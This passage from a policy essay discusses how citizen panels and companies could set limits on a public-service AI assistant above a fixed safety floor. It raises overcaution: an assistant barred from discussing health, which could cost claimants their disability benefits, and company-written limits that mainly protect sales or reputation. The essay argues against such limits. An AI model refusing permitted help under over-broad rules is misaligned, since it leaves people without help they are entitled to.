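Proposition E shows that people sometimes vote for less protection. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, many participants wanted political content tailored to individuals, which the company refused for good reasons. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that an answer acceptable to a majority may systematically fail a minority, and that averaging preferences hides this. They would apply hard limits on safety, legality and privacy before considering any preferences.

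A city could give its panel power above a floor of that kind. The panel could shorten the time claimants wait for a caseworker, for example, but it couldn't let the assistant treat people differently because of their religion. Letting the panel only tighten rules would be simpler, but stricter rules can do harm. A complete ban on discussing health, for instance, could make some claimants lose their disability benefits. The floor should therefore protect particular rights, including the right to get help.

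Some safety limits shouldn't be put to a vote. A jury isn't needed to decide whether a chatbot should help build a biological weapon, and explaining the dangerous details to jurors could itself be a risk. But the company usually writes the list of such limits, and it could add rules that mainly protect its sales or reputation. It should publish the list with a reason for each limit, and let a panel bring challenges to a reviewer the company doesn't employ. If a reason is too dangerous to publish, the reviewer can examine it in private and report whether the limit is really about safety.
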